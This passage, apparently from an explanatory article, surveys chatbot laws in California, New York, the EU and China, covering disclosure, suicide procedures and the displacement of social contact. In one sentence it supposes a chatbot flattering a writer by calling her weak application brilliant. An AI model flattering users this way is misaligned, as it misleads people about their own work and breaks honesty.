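Laws on chatbots have concentrated on deception and safety. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. A New York law in force since November 2025 has similar rules on disclosure and suicide. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned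 manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but telling a writer that her weak application is brilliant would be unlikely to meet that standard.

China's internet regulator addressed displacement more directly in draft rules published in December 2025. The rules would forbid companies that offer humanlike chatbots from making it a design goal to replace social interaction. A company could obey that rule and still sell an assistant that people consult instead of their friends, as long as it hadn't designed the assistant for that purpose.
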